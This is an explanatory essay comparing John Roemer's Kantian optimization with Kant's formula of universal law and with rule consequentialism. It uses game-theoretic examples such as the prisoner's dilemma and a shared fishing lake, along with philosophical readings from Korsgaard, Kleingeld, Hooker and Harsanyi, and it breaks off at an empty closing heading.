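# Is Kantian optimization Kantian or a form of rule consequentialism?

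## Kantian optimization, its origin and the dispute over its name

Kantian optimization is a decision rule from economics under which each person chooses the action that would give them the best result if everyone took it. The economist John Roemer, of Yale University, developed it from the 1990s on to explain how people cooperate, for instance why so many of them recycle when nobody is watching and one household's rubbish makes no visible difference. He named it after Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who held that a person may act only on principles that could serve as laws for everyone. Critics dispute the name because they think a procedure that ranks actions by what would happen if everyone took them belongs to rule consequentialism, a rival school that judges rules by their results.

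### Two ways to reason in a prisoner's dilemma

Economists use games to study cooperation. A game has players, a set of actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number measuring how good the outcome is for that player. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Natalie Gold sets out with small numbers in her review of Roemer's book *How we cooperate*. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell, the first payoff goes to the player who picks the row.

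| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns her one point more in either case, so she defects. The game is symmetric, so the column player defects too, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

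In Nash optimization, each player chooses the best action for themselves while taking the others' actions as fixed. When every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, a concept that the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because both players would be better off if they both cooperated.

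A Kantian optimizer looks at the same table and considers which action she would like both players to take, so she compares only two cells. She gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so she cooperates. She ignores the 3 and the 0 because they arise only when the players act differently, and so she isn't tempted to exploit the other player. Two players who reason this way get 2 each in a single round, without threats or an agreement.

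She compares only her own payoffs, 2 and 1, and the other player's gain is no part of her reason. Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, gives the example of two people who build a house together because neither could build a decent shelter alone. Neither needs to care that the other will be sheltered too. Economists had mostly explained cooperation by the threat of punishment in later rounds, or by adding something to people's preferences, such as a taste for fairness or the "warm glow" of having done good. Roemer instead leaves preferences selfish and changes the way people optimize. Later economists read him the same way. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026), for example, distinguishes his equilibrium from concepts built on the Golden Rule because each Kantian agent maximizes her own payoff.

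An altruist would often do the same thing for a different reason. Suppose a player wants to maximize the sum of the two payoffs but still takes the other's action as fixed. If the other player cooperates, the sum is 4 if she cooperates and 3 if she defects. If the other player defects, the sum is 3 if she cooperates and 2 if she defects. She therefore cooperates in both cases. Roemer finds that in symmetric games, where all players face the same choice on the same terms, his equilibrium is always a Nash equilibrium among players who each maximize everyone's total payoff. An economist cannot tell from the outcome of such a game which kind of player produced it. Roemer conjectures that experiments would not support the altruistic explanation.

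The Kantian's reasoning also does not bind the other player, so a Kantian who meets a Nash optimizer gets 0, the worst payoff in the table. Roemer accepts that Nash optimization is rational in a true one-off encounter. He thinks people turn to Kantian reasoning when they are in the same situation and have reason to trust one another, and that many are "conditional Kantians" who join in once enough others do. The risk of exploitation set off a debate in 2020 among Roemer, Sher, and Braham and van Hees. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) describes this as a debate over whether Kantian optimization can count as rational or has to rely on motives other than material gain.

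### Simple Kantian equilibrium and the fishing lake

The general definition takes little more than the table did. Let n players each choose a number E from the same range: hours of work, say, or money for a common project. In a symmetric game one function V gives every player's payoff, and V(E, …, E) is what each player gets when all of them choose E. A simple Kantian equilibrium is the common action E∗ that maximizes V(E, …, E), so that

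V(E∗, …, E∗) ≥ V(E, …, E) for every E in the range.

Every player prefers that they all choose E∗ over any other common action. They can agree on it without communicating because they are all maximizing the same function. Kantian optimization differs from Nash optimization only in the alternatives a player considers. A Kantian optimizer considers what happens if everyone's action changes together, rather than if she changes hers alone.

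Roemer's standard example is a lake shared by fishers who each keep what they catch. The total catch grows with the total hours of fishing, but more and more slowly as the lake gets crowded, so an extra hour by one fisher lowers what everybody else's hours bring in. The Nash optimizer ignores that loss because it falls on others. She adds hours until what one more hour adds to her own catch is just worth the effort. This private gain is a weighted average of the lake's average yield per hour and what the extra hour adds to the total catch. With eight equal fishers, seven eighths of the weight falls on the average yield, which is the larger number. So all of them fish too much, and all would be better off if everyone cut back. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

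Now suppose the fishers are Kantian optimizers, and let G be the function that turns total hours into total catch. If each of the n fishers works E hours, each takes home G(nE)/n. When they all add a little time, each fisher's catch grows at the rate G′(nE) per hour she adds, which is also the rate at which one more hour adds to the lake's total catch. She stops adding hours when this gain no longer repays her effort. This is also the condition for Pareto efficiency, so the lake is no longer overused. Her reasoning is still self-regarding, because she counts the damage her neighbours' extra hours would do to her catch but not the damage hers would do to theirs.

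In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, Roemer (2015) applies the idea to a laboratory version of the lake that Walker and Ostrom had used in experiments. Eight players divide their tokens between a safe investment, which pays 5 cents a token, and a shared resource. If the players put a total of X tokens into the shared resource, it returns 23X − X²/4 cents, which they split in proportion to what each put in. When everyone puts in x tokens, each player gains 18x − 2x² cents over the safe investment. Nash optimizers each put in 8 tokens and gain 16 cents, while Kantian optimizers each put in 4.5 tokens and gain 40.5 cents.

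In the same example, Kantians are vulnerable to exploitation. One Nash optimizer among seven Kantians would do best to put in 20.25 tokens, if she had that many. She would gain about 102 cents and reduce each Kantian's gain to about 23 cents. The Kantians would still get more than the 16 cents each member of an all-Nash group gets, but far less than the 40.5 cents each would get if all eight were Kantians. This vulnerability helps explain why Roemer makes trust a condition.

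A game is strictly monotone if raising one player's action always raises the other players' payoffs, or always lowers them. Contributions to a public park raise the others' payoffs, and hours on the lake lower them. Roemer proved that in every strictly monotone game, including the dilemma and the lake, a simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The lake illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose some other plan were at least as good as E∗ for everyone and better for someone. The fisher with the fewest hours under that plan would do better still if all the others cut their hours to match hers. She would then prefer that common level to E∗, which is impossible because E∗ is by definition the common level she likes best.

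Efficiency here means that no other combination of actions within the game does better. Roemer obtains a stronger result for the lake, that even an elaborate scheme for redistributing the fish could not improve on the equilibrium for everyone. In games with a short list of actions, the guarantee covers only pure strategies, as Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) point out in *Kant-Q*, so players who randomize between actions can sometimes all do better. When the fishers differ in skill or taste, they will usually disagree about the best common number of hours, so Roemer turns to multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, a set of actions that no player would want everyone to scale up or down by the same factor.

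### From Laffont to Roemer

The label is older than Roemer's theory. Laffont (1975) subtitled *Macroeconomic Constraints, Economic Efficiency and Ethics* "an Introduction to Kantian Economics". Roemer's theory grew out of work on a socialist ideal. In 1993 he and Joaquim Silvestre were studying economies that are Pareto efficient and divide their product in proportion to labour, and they proved that such divisions exist under very general conditions. A few years later he noticed that these divisions were stable if people optimized in what he now calls the Kantian way. *Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer 2010) developed this observation into a concept for games in general, in its multiplicative form.

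Roemer came last to the simple version of the theory, which introductions put first. He credits its formulation to Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg, who in 2003 described a person looking for the action that would maximize social welfare if everyone acted like her. Roemer kept the condition that everyone acts alike but replaced social welfare with the chooser's own payoff. He concedes that this change may seem to make no difference among people with identical preferences, but he considers it crucial when their preferences differ. *Kantian optimization* (Roemer 2015) offered the theory as a "microfoundation for cooperation", an account of cooperation that starts from how individuals decide. The 2019 book *How We Cooperate* extended it to taxation, carbon emissions and a design for market socialism.

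Others gave only partial weight to universal adoption, the imagined case in which everyone does the same. The agent in Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2013) maximizes (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x), where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against someone who plays y, and κ, the "degree of morality", lies between 0 and 1. She is a Nash optimizer at κ = 0 and a Kantian one at κ = 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, she cooperates when κ exceeds one half.

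*The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) lists studies that apply the theory to tax competition, climate policy, company mergers and childhood vaccination. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the theory in computer science, writing a learning algorithm for AI agents that updates its estimates only after rounds in which all agents happened to take the same action. Their agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and sustained a simulated fishery with up to 200 participants.

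### What the name claims

Kant's formula of universal law requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, which links the action to its circumstances and purpose. Some maxims fail because nobody can think of them as universal laws without contradiction, and others because nobody can consistently will them as such.

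In the 2015 paper on the lake experiment, Roemer wrote that the simple Kantian optimizer is applying Kant's categorical imperative, which he paraphrased as taking the action one would desire to have universalized. This paraphrase replaces Kant's maxim with an action, and what a person can will with what a person desires. Roemer is more guarded in the first chapter of the book, where he notes that Kant's imperatives are unconditional while his own protocol depends on trust, so "quasi-moral optimization" would be the more precise term. He adds in a footnote that Kant's hypothetical imperative, which binds only those who have a certain aim, might suit the texts better, and that he uses the word "Kantian" for its "suggestive meaning" without implying any deeper Kantian justification. He kept the word partly because economists were already using it.

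That disclaimer protects Roemer from the charge of misreading Kant, but it doesn't settle what kind of moral reasoning his optimizers are doing, if it is moral reasoning at all. Other economists have been less cautious. Alger and Weibull, for instance, present the goal of choosing whatever would yield the highest payoff if everybody chose it as an application of the categorical imperative.

The rival description comes from rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it accords with the rules whose general acceptance has the best consequences, impartially judged. Rule utilitarianism, the version that the economist John Harsanyi defended, judges consequences by total or average welfare. Kant and the rule consequentialist both have a person imagine that everyone follows the same principle, but Kant then looks for a contradiction, while the rule consequentialist compares results.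 The fisher on Roemer's lake also compares results, but only for herself. The dispute is over which of the two procedures, if either, she is carrying out.

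## What Kant's formula of universal law tests

In the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant restates the formula of universal law as the requirement to act as if your maxim were to become, through your will, a law of nature. In the imagined world, everyone with the same purpose in the same circumstances always acts on that maxim.

### Maxims and the steps of the test

The philosopher Onora O'Neill writes the form of a maxim as "In circumstances C, I will do action A, to achieve end E." Kant's example of a shopkeeper helps to explain why a maxim includes the end. The shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child who would never notice an overcharge. He may do this to protect his reputation, or because he thinks overcharging is wrong. His customers get the same honest service either way, but Kant credits him with a good will only if he acts for the sake of honesty. In *Maxims*, Mandle (2023)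 infers that a maxim must include the deed, its end and the incentive, which is whatever the agent finds worthwhile about the deed or the end.

Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, lays the test out as a procedure, following an influential interpretation by John Rawls and his students:

1. State the maxim on which you propose to act.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone in your circumstances acts on it. If you cannot conceive of such a world, or if your plan would be bound to fail there, the maxim involves a contradiction in conception.
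3. Ask whether universal adoption would defeat any intention that you must have simply because you are a human agent. If it would, the maxim involves a contradiction in the will.
4. If the maxim passes both checks, you may act on it. If it fails either, you may not.

The first step calls for honesty, since a person could otherwise tailor a maxim to pass.

### Two maxims that fail

A man in distress needs to borrow money. He knows he can't repay it and that nobody will lend him anything unless he firmly promises to. His maxim is that whenever he believes he is short of money, he will borrow some and promise to pay it back, although he knows he never will.

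Kant first separates the question of whether a false promise is prudent from the question of whether it accords with duty. It may well be imprudent, since a liar who loses people's trust can end up in worse trouble than he was trying to escape. A shrewd man might therefore make it a habit to promise only what he means to do. Kant grants this, but he thinks the shrewd man is only worrying about consequences, and that breaking the habit will sometimes benefit him.

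To find out whether the lie is wrong, the man supposes that his maxim is a universal law. Under this law, everyone who believes he is in need promises whatever he likes, with no intention of keeping his word. Nobody would believe such promises, and people would laugh at them as "vain pretense". The law would make it impossible to promise or to get what the promise was for. The man therefore cannot even think of his maxim as a universal law without contradiction.

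Kant rejects the maxim because it cannot be part of a possible system of universal laws, and "not for the sake of any disadvantage" to the liar or to anyone else. A single lie in the real world would probably leave the practice of promising unchanged, and the man might well get his money, but neither affects the argument. Nor does Kant say that a world without promises would be unhappy.

Another man is doing well and sees others struggling, but thinks that has nothing to do with him. He won't rob or even envy them, but he doesn't want to contribute to their welfare. Kant admits that the human race could get by if everyone thought like this. He even says people would do better than in a world where they talk about benevolence and sometimes practise it, but also cheat one another whenever they can. The maxim therefore involves no contradiction in conception.

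But Kant argues that the man cannot will it as a law, because he may one day need the love and sympathy of others. He would then have no hope of the help he wants, because of a law he willed himself. His will would conflict with itself, which is a contradiction in the will.

Of Kant's examples, refusing help sounds the most like Kantian optimization, because the man seems to compare a world with help and a world without it and pick the one that suits him better. If that were all he was doing, someone rich and healthy enough might reasonably gamble on never needing help. Millgram's reconstruction rules this out. A rational agent sets himself ends, and he can't know now which ends he will adopt later. Being human, he will adopt some that he can't achieve alone, even if he only wants to move a kitchen table or find his way in a strange town. In a world without help his projects would repeatedly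 fail, so to will that world is to will the frustration of his own agency. Millgram insists that the question is whether he *can* will it, not whether he would like the result.

This argument depends on facts about human beings. Millgram says a similar argument against violence would fail for the characters in the *Road Runner* cartoons, where Wile E. Coyote crawls out from under a fallen rock with no lasting injury. By the same reasoning, creatures who never needed help could will a law of not helping.

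Kant connects contradictions in conception with strict duties and contradictions in the will with wide ones. A person must never make a lying promise, but he has some choice about when and whom to help. Kant thinks that in both cases the wrongdoer wants the opposite of his maxim to remain the law for everyone, with an exception for himself.

### Three readings of the contradiction

Kant does not make clear what sort of contradiction he has in mind, especially in the false promise example. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sorts the existing answers into three readings.

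On the logical reading, a world in which everyone acts on the maxim is inconceivable. If everyone in need made false promises, lenders would stop accepting them and the practice of promising repayment would die out. The man would have to imagine a world in which he and everyone like him make such promises even though promising no longer exists.

On the teleological reading, the man imagines a system of nature in which everything is well suited to some purpose. Promises serve to create trust and the cooperation that trust makes possible. If everyone made false promises, promising would no longer be well suited to this purpose. H. J. Paton, the main defender of this reading, had in mind a harmony of human purposes rather than purposes found in nature. On his version, the man asks whether a will aiming at such a harmony could choose his maxim as a law.

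On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, universal adoption of the maxim would defeat the agent's own purpose. The man wants to get money by making a false promise. If this were the standard way for people in need to get money, no lender would believe his promise, and he would get no loan. He therefore wills an end while also willing a world in which his means cannot achieve it.

The choice of reading hardly matters for the false promise, because in that world promises would stop working for the same reason that they would stop existing. The readings differ over actions that do not rely on a social practice. Korsgaard considers a mother whose maxim is to kill children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. However many mothers did this, killing would still be possible, because it depends on the laws of nature and not on a convention. On the logical reading,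 the maxim therefore involves no contradiction in conception. Paul Dietrichson, who defended that reading, handled a similar case by appealing to the contradiction in the will instead. Korsgaard objects that this would make the duty not to kill a child a wide duty, like the duty to help others.

The teleological reading looks more promising here because it also assigns purposes to natural actions and instincts, but the agent may not share those purposes. Kant argues that suicide from self-love turns a feeling meant to further life into one that destroys it. A man set on suicide can reply that he doesn't care whether the feeling serves that purpose, or whether anyone has it. Paton's version has a similar gap, since he must assume that a harmony of human purposes requires promises.

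The practical reading needs only a purpose the agent already has. This lets Korsgaard answer Hegel, who objected that a world without deposits or promises contains no contradiction unless we assume they ought to exist. She replies that the false promiser wants promising to exist, because he plans to use it. The British philosopher F. H. Bradley complained that the test was so strong that it would condemn helping the poor, since there would be no poor left to help if everyone did it. But the helper's purpose is to relieve poverty, which a world without poverty fulfils.

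Korsgaard bases what she regards as her best argument on Kant's account of means and ends. Kant holds that anyone who wills an end also wills, so far as he is rational, the necessary means within his power. Someone who wills an end, rather than merely wishing for it, sees himself as the cause that will bring it about, and a cause works through means. If he rejects the only means to his end, he contradicts himself in a specifically practical way. The false promiser contradicts himself in this way because his maxim relies on the belief that a false promise will get him ready cash, yet he wills a world in which this belief is false. Someone who refuses to help others also contradicts himself in this sense, but in his case universal adoption of the maxim defeats a purpose that belongs to every will, such as being effective in pursuing its ends.

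Understood in this way, the test picks out actions that work only because most people don't do them. A lie works because other people are honest. If every applicant cheated in an entrance examination, the school would find another way to choose its students. Korsgaard extends the idea to some violent acts by arguing that a person who wants a thing also wants to be secure in having it. Someone who murders a rival for a job could not be secure in it if murder were the usual way to get one. She concedes that the extension has limits, since a killer who wants only revenge, or a man who kills himself to end his misery, achieves his purpose however many others do the same. For revenge killings she would rather use another of Kant's formulas, which requires people to treat humanity as an end in itself.

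### Willing a maxim and willing a law

Korsgaard places the contradiction inside the imagined world, where the agent acts on his maxim and fails to achieve his purpose. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, thinks this neglects the words "at the same time" (*zugleich*) in Kant's formula. On her reading, a maxim fails when willing it as one's own principle of action contradicts simultaneously willing that it be a universal law.

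In Kleingeld's simplest example, someone who wills that she eat chocolate and also wills that nobody eat chocolate contradicts herself, because "nobody" includes her. Similarly, the false promiser wills that he get money by making a false promise, but in willing his maxim as a law, he also wills that nobody get money that way. Kleingeld says his failure in the imagined world produces the contradiction, but the contradiction is between his two acts of will.

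A world of people who refuse to help is possible, so Kleingeld has to find the contradiction in the content of the maxim. She takes the man in Kant's example to be an ordinary egoist, who will never help others but wants their help when he needs it. If his maxim were a universal law, nobody would ever help anyone, so in willing it as a universal law he would will both that others help him and that they don't.

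Kleingeld's account uses "contradiction" in its everyday sense and needs no theory of what every will must want. It also fits Kant's remark that the wrongdoer wants a law for everyone and an exception for himself. She finds an early version of the idea in Kant's notes from around 1764, where a thief wills something from a private point of view and rejects it from a public one. But her argument applies to fewer people than Korsgaard's does. As Kleingeld acknowledges, somebody whose maxim was neither to give help nor to accept it would avoid this contradiction. Korsgaard could still object that such a person was willing against the effectiveness of his own will.

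### Permitted or forbidden

Korsgaard, Kleingeld and Millgram disagree about the contradiction, but all three treat the formula as a test that classifies a maxim as either permitted or forbidden. The test does not rank permitted maxims. If it permits someone to spend Saturday either gardening or reading, it does not show which would be better. The editor of an English translation of Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* takes the formula to be more limited still. He argues that it can only disqualify particular maxims and that it establishes no positive duties except the duty to help others.

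In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law as a Test of Causality*, Wolf doubts that the formula directly tests whether an action is permissible. He sees no obvious reason why an action should be wrong just because its maxim cannot be universal. In his view, the formula tests whether a maxim could be the real cause of an action, since for Kant nothing counts as a cause unless a law connects it with its effect. Moral verdicts come later, but the test's immediate result is still a yes or a no.

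Kant's test and Kantian optimization give different results in the laboratory version of Roemer's lake. Suppose a player puts 8 tokens into the shared resource in order to earn more than the safe investment pays. If all eight players did this, each would still earn 16 cents more than from the safe investment, so universal adoption would not defeat her purpose. Nor would it if she wanted to earn as much as she could given the others' choices, because 8 tokens is her best reply when everyone else puts in 8. Neither version of her maxim threatens anyone's agency. The maxim of putting in 4.5 tokens also passes, so on the practical reading she may do either. A Kantian optimizer has to choose 4.5, because universal adoption would then bring her 40.5 cents. The procedures agree only about the exploiter who puts in 20.25 tokens to beat the safe investment, whose maxim fails because each player would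 end up about 456 cents worse off than with the safe investment if everyone did the same.

### Facts about outcomes and the value of outcomes

In the token example, the Kantian also had to work out what would happen if everyone did the same. All the readings allow this, but they differ on which facts count. Kleingeld counts only what universal adoption would necessarily and immediately bring with it, and she assumes that everyone in the imagined world knows the law. A man cannot make a real promise if he and the lender both know he won't keep it, so Kleingeld doesn't need to predict that trust would gradually wear away.

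Millgram points out that such forecasts are often wrong. Airlines routinely publish schedules they know they cannot meet, and passengers still believe them. A Kantian could accept whatever psychologists discover about trust and adjust the moral verdicts to match, but Millgram thinks it is more in Kant's spirit to ask what a rational person would believe once it was obvious that everybody lied.

Using such facts is different from valuing outcomes. The false promiser needs to know whether his lie would still work, which he can find out without judging whether the imagined world is good. Suppose false promises came to an end, lenders began to ask for security, and fewer borrowers ruined themselves. Everyone might be better off under such a law, but the maxim would still fail because nobody could get a loan by lying. Conversely, as Millgram stresses, courses of action with awful consequences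 can pass the test. Korsgaard's revenge killer may be one example.

John Stuart Mill charged that Kant relies on consequences. One could bring consequences into the test by defining a rational being as one that cannot will bad results. Korsgaard rejects this move as circular, because Kant wants to show that reason leads to morality and the definition would build morality into reason.

The distinction is harder to keep sharp for contradictions in the will. For Millgram, the lack of help only has to be "enough of an impediment" to the projects that a rational person might take up; it does not have to make every project collapse. Deciding how much is enough requires a judgement of degree about how agents would fare under the law, so consequences matter more here than they do for the false promise. But the test still sets a threshold rather than ranking maxims. Once a maxim leaves people able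 enough to pursue their ends, the verdict does not depend on whether another maxim would leave them more able.

### A power our wills lack

Forschler argues in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"* that Kant started from a sound idea but that his formula tests something else. The idea, now called moral supervenience, is that if certain circumstances and a certain purpose justify one person's action, they justify the same action by anyone who shares them. But a person who applies the formula asks whether she could rationally adopt a maxim if her adopting it made everyone else adopt it too. Her choice has no such effect in real life, so in Forschler's view she is taking guidance that suits "a magical agent" whose choices others have to follow.

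Forschler describes several maxims that pass the test for this reason. One is to drive on the left in order to arrive safely. If everyone did this, everyone would arrive safely, but someone who does it in a country where people drive on the right may well kill someone. Another is to refrain from all violence in order to promote peace, which works if everybody does it but can lead to disaster if others don't. A third is to divide the help that people need by the number of those able to give it, and to provide only one's own share. If the others don't help, the needy get a fraction of what they need. Forschler accepts that a maxim that fails Kant's test is bad, but denies that passing is enough to make a maxim good. He makes the same objection to rule utilitarianism, which also judges rules by what would happen if most people followed them. A Kantian optimizer who cooperates with a defector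 and gets 0 has a similar problem.

A Kantian can reply that the test involves no belief in magic. Millgram notes that a person can will that others act on her policy without affecting what they do, because they are not subject to her will. Korsgaard had explained the purpose of imagining universal adoption long before Forschler wrote. She argues that a purpose is a sufficient reason for an action only if the connection between them holds universally, just as one event is the sufficient cause of another only if the connection between them always holds. If everyone who needed money made false promises, needing money would no longer give anyone a reason to make one. The liar's need was therefore never a sufficient reason, and he can discover this without influencing anybody.

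Korsgaard's account gives a good reason to imagine universal adoption, and it works well against cheats. It works less well against the left-hand driver, whose reason would still hold if everyone drove on the left but fails in France, where people drive on the right. He could sensibly change his maxim to driving as the local convention requires, but Forschler observes that the formula doesn't require him to revise a maxim that has already passed.

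Forschler would replace the test for contradiction with a requirement to maximize a probability. He imagines someone who rolls six dice every morning and, if they all come up sixes, kills a person that day provided he can gain by it. If everyone did this, life would be much more dangerous, but people could still achieve most of their purposes. Universal adoption would make nothing impossible, so the maxim would pass. Forschler concludes that it isn't enough to ask whether universal adoption would make success impossible. A person should ask how *probable* it is that her rational purposes will succeed when others act on the maxim, however many of them do, and should will the conditions that make success most likely. This requirement rules out the dice-roller's maxim.

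## Rule consequentialism and whose good it promotes

Forschler proposes ranking maxims by their chances of success instead of sorting them into permitted and forbidden. Rule consequentialists rank rules by how good the results are for everyone. George Berkeley was arguably the first rule consequentialist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). He wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should guide us when we frame a moral rule, and that the rule should then guide what we do.

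### Rules, acceptance and impartial value

Brad Hooker developed rule consequentialism at length in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) and defines it compactly in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020). On this definition, the best code of rules is the one with the highest expected value if people widely internalized it. An act is wrong exactly when this code forbids it, and it is wrong because the code forbids it. People internalize a rule when it shapes their motives and habits, which takes more than memorizing it. The expected value of a code is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a code with a 40 per cent chance of producing 5 units of good and a 60 per cent chance of producing 3 units of harm has an expected value of 2 − 1.8, or 0.2.

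Act consequentialists judge each act by its own results. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, nobody saw you, and the truth will only annoy her. An act consequentialist may have to conclude that lying is right. Hooker's code forbids lying except to prevent a disaster, so the lie is wrong even though it would do slightly more good.

Most act consequentialists also advise people to live by rules. People rarely know enough to work out the results of every act, and they tend to favour themselves when they try. Nobody could trust a neighbour who broke promises whenever he calculated that doing so would produce more good. But act consequentialists treat the rules only as a working method, so someone who follows them faithfully may still act wrongly, whereas Hooker holds that the rules determine which acts are wrong.

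Early rule consequentialists asked what would happen if people complied with a code, but later ones, including Hooker, ask what would happen if people accepted it, because accepting a rule has effects beyond compliance. Parents who accepted a rule against taking a special interest in their own children would be miserable even before they acted on it. The burden of teaching a code also counts against it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple code is worth n once people have accepted it, and a more demanding code is worth n + 5. Getting a new generation to absorb the code subtracts 1 for the simple code and 7 for the demanding one, so the simple code is better overall, at n − 1 compared with n − 2.

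Hooker supposes that the overwhelming majority of each new generation, say 90 per cent, accepts the code. If everyone obeyed the code, nobody would need rules about punishment, and since every rule takes effort to teach, the best code would leave them out. He admits that the figure of 90 per cent is somewhat arbitrary. Holly Smith has pointed out that the value of a code then depends on what the other 10 per cent believe. Some philosophers avoid the problem by comparing what would happen if society *taught* each code to everyone, however many people came to accept it.

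Roemer's optimizer makes a much simpler comparison because she imagines that all the players take the same action. She therefore doesn't count the effort of teaching anyone to take it, and she needs no rule for dealing with people who refuse. She resembles the early rule consequentialists, who considered only the consequences of compliance.

The other part of Hooker's definition is value, which he understands impartially. A utilitarian counts a benefit to one person as much as an equal benefit to anyone else. Suppose that under one arrangement 10,000 people have 1 unit of welfare each and 100,000 people have 10, while under another the smaller group has 8 each and the larger group 9. The totals are 1,010,000 and 980,000, so a utilitarian prefers the first. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off. If they count the smaller group's welfare five times, the totals become 1,050,000 and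 1,300,000, and they prefer the second. Both views are impartial because the totals don't depend on which group the person calculating them belongs to.

Rules with an impartial justification can still allow people to favour those close to them. Hooker thinks the best code would require parents to take special responsibility for their own children, because children need someone who knows them well, and the world would be more miserable if nobody took such responsibility. A mother who puts her own child first would be following a rule that is good for children in general. The code would also limit how much anyone has to sacrifice for strangers, because very demanding rules are hard to instil.

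### Harsanyi's single strategy for everyone

John Harsanyi put rule utilitarianism into a form that economists could use. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, Harsanyi (1985) defines the correct moral rule as the one that would yield the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in all similar situations. An action is right if it conforms to that rule.

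He treats every utilitarian decision as a problem of maximizing social utility under a constraint. Let W be social utility, and let a strategy s be a complete plan of what to do in each situation. An act utilitarian takes the strategies of all the other utilitarians as fixed and chooses the strategy of her own that makes W as large as possible. A rule utilitarian assumes that all utilitarians will use the same strategy, so she chooses s to maximize

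W(s, …, s).

Suppose a measure worth 5 to society passes only if two utilitarians both vote for it, and each loses 1 by voting. An act utilitarian who expects the other to stay at home will stay at home too, because she would lose 1 by voting and achieve nothing. If both expect this, the measure fails, although neither has made a mistake. Rule utilitarians compare the outcome if both vote, which is worth 5 − 2 = 3, with the outcome if both stay at home, which is worth 0, so they vote.

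Roemer makes the same move when he replaces Nash optimization with Kantian optimization, except that his chooser considers her own payoff instead of social utility.

Hooker evaluates a rule by what would happen if people accepted it, whereas Harsanyi's definition is based on what would happen if people who are already morally motivated followed it. Everyone else's behaviour can stay as it is, so Harsanyi need not stipulate that 90 per cent of people accept the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is among the writers who considered not only the acts a rule produces but also its effects on people's incentives and on their confidence in one another.

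In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977), Harsanyi uses what he calls an equiprobability model to argue that social utility should depend on individual preferences. On this model, a person makes a moral judgement when she ranks outcomes as she would if she had the same chance of being anyone in society. Her expected utility is then the average of everyone's utility. Harsanyi thus gets impartial value from a self-interested choice by removing the information that would let the chooser favour herself.

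### Utilitarian voters

Economists took up Harsanyi's idea to explain why people vote. A single vote almost never decides a large election, so someone who weighs the trouble of voting against the effect of her own vote should stay home. Harsanyi's 1977 paper includes an example with two candidates, one better for society than the other. A fixed share of the population votes for the worse candidate, and enough rule utilitarians vote to defeat him.

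Feddersen and Sandroni (2002), in *A Theory of Participation in Elections*, object that Harsanyi doesn't explain why anybody votes for the worse candidate. If everyone agreed about social welfare, nobody would vote for the worse candidate, so a single vote could elect the better one at almost no cost. Their own model has two types of citizen, who favour different candidates. All citizens want their candidate to win and want society's total cost of voting to be as low as possible. Citizens of each type look for the best rule for their type to follow, taking the other type's behaviour as fixed. The best rule is to vote if your cost of voting is below a certain threshold and otherwise abstain.

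Some citizens get satisfaction from doing their part and do it as long as the satisfaction outweighs the burden. Others get none and always abstain. Feddersen and Sandroni rank the rules by what happens when only the first group complies, so their agents, like Hooker's legislators, plan for imperfect compliance. The model predicts high turnout in large elections, with a minority turning out at a higher rate than the majority. The majority's candidate still wins more often than not.

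Coate and Conlin (2004), in *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout*, tested a related model on Texas referenda about liquor sales and found its predictions broadly consistent with the data. The model keeps Harsanyi's mathematics, with one rule for all who reason alike, but each side chooses the rule that maximizes its own supporters' total utility rather than everyone's.

Narrowing the group further brings rule consequentialism closer to Roemer's view. Grillo (2020), in *Ethical Voting in Heterogenous Groups*, compares group utilitarians with Kantian voters who care only about their own utility. He lets supporters of the same candidate differ in how much they want him to win. Suppose first that the cost of voting also varies between people, who choose their rule before they learn their own cost. Group utilitarians then all use the same cost threshold for voting, however strongly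 they feel. If keen supporters voted at a cost of 6 while lukewarm ones stayed at home at a cost of 4, the group could get the same number of votes at a lower total cost by having some lukewarm supporters vote in place of keen ones. Grillo considers this a weakness of the model, because people who care more about the result do vote more.

His Kantian voters are in a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, in which no supporter would want everyone on her side to raise or lower their turnout by the same factor. Each weighs the increase in her side's chance of victory, multiplied by what victory is worth to *her*, against her own extra cost. Those with more at stake accept a higher cost, so they vote more often.

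The Kantians produce exactly as many votes as the group utilitarians when voting costs everyone the same, but not when costs vary. With equal costs, each supporter's gain from a slightly higher turnout equals her own extra cost in equilibrium. Adding up these equations for all supporters gives the condition for maximizing the group's total utility. The Kantians therefore reach the utilitarian total without aiming at it. They also share the burden according to how much each of them cares, whereas the utilitarian model does not specify who votes.

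The people whose good a voter counts need not be the people whose behaviour she imagines changing with hers. Alger, Dierks and Laslier (2025), in *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?*, study voters who imagine that all others behave like them and voters who imagine this only of their fellow partisans. Either kind of voter could judge the result by her own interests, her party's or everyone's.

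### Social welfare or one's own payoff

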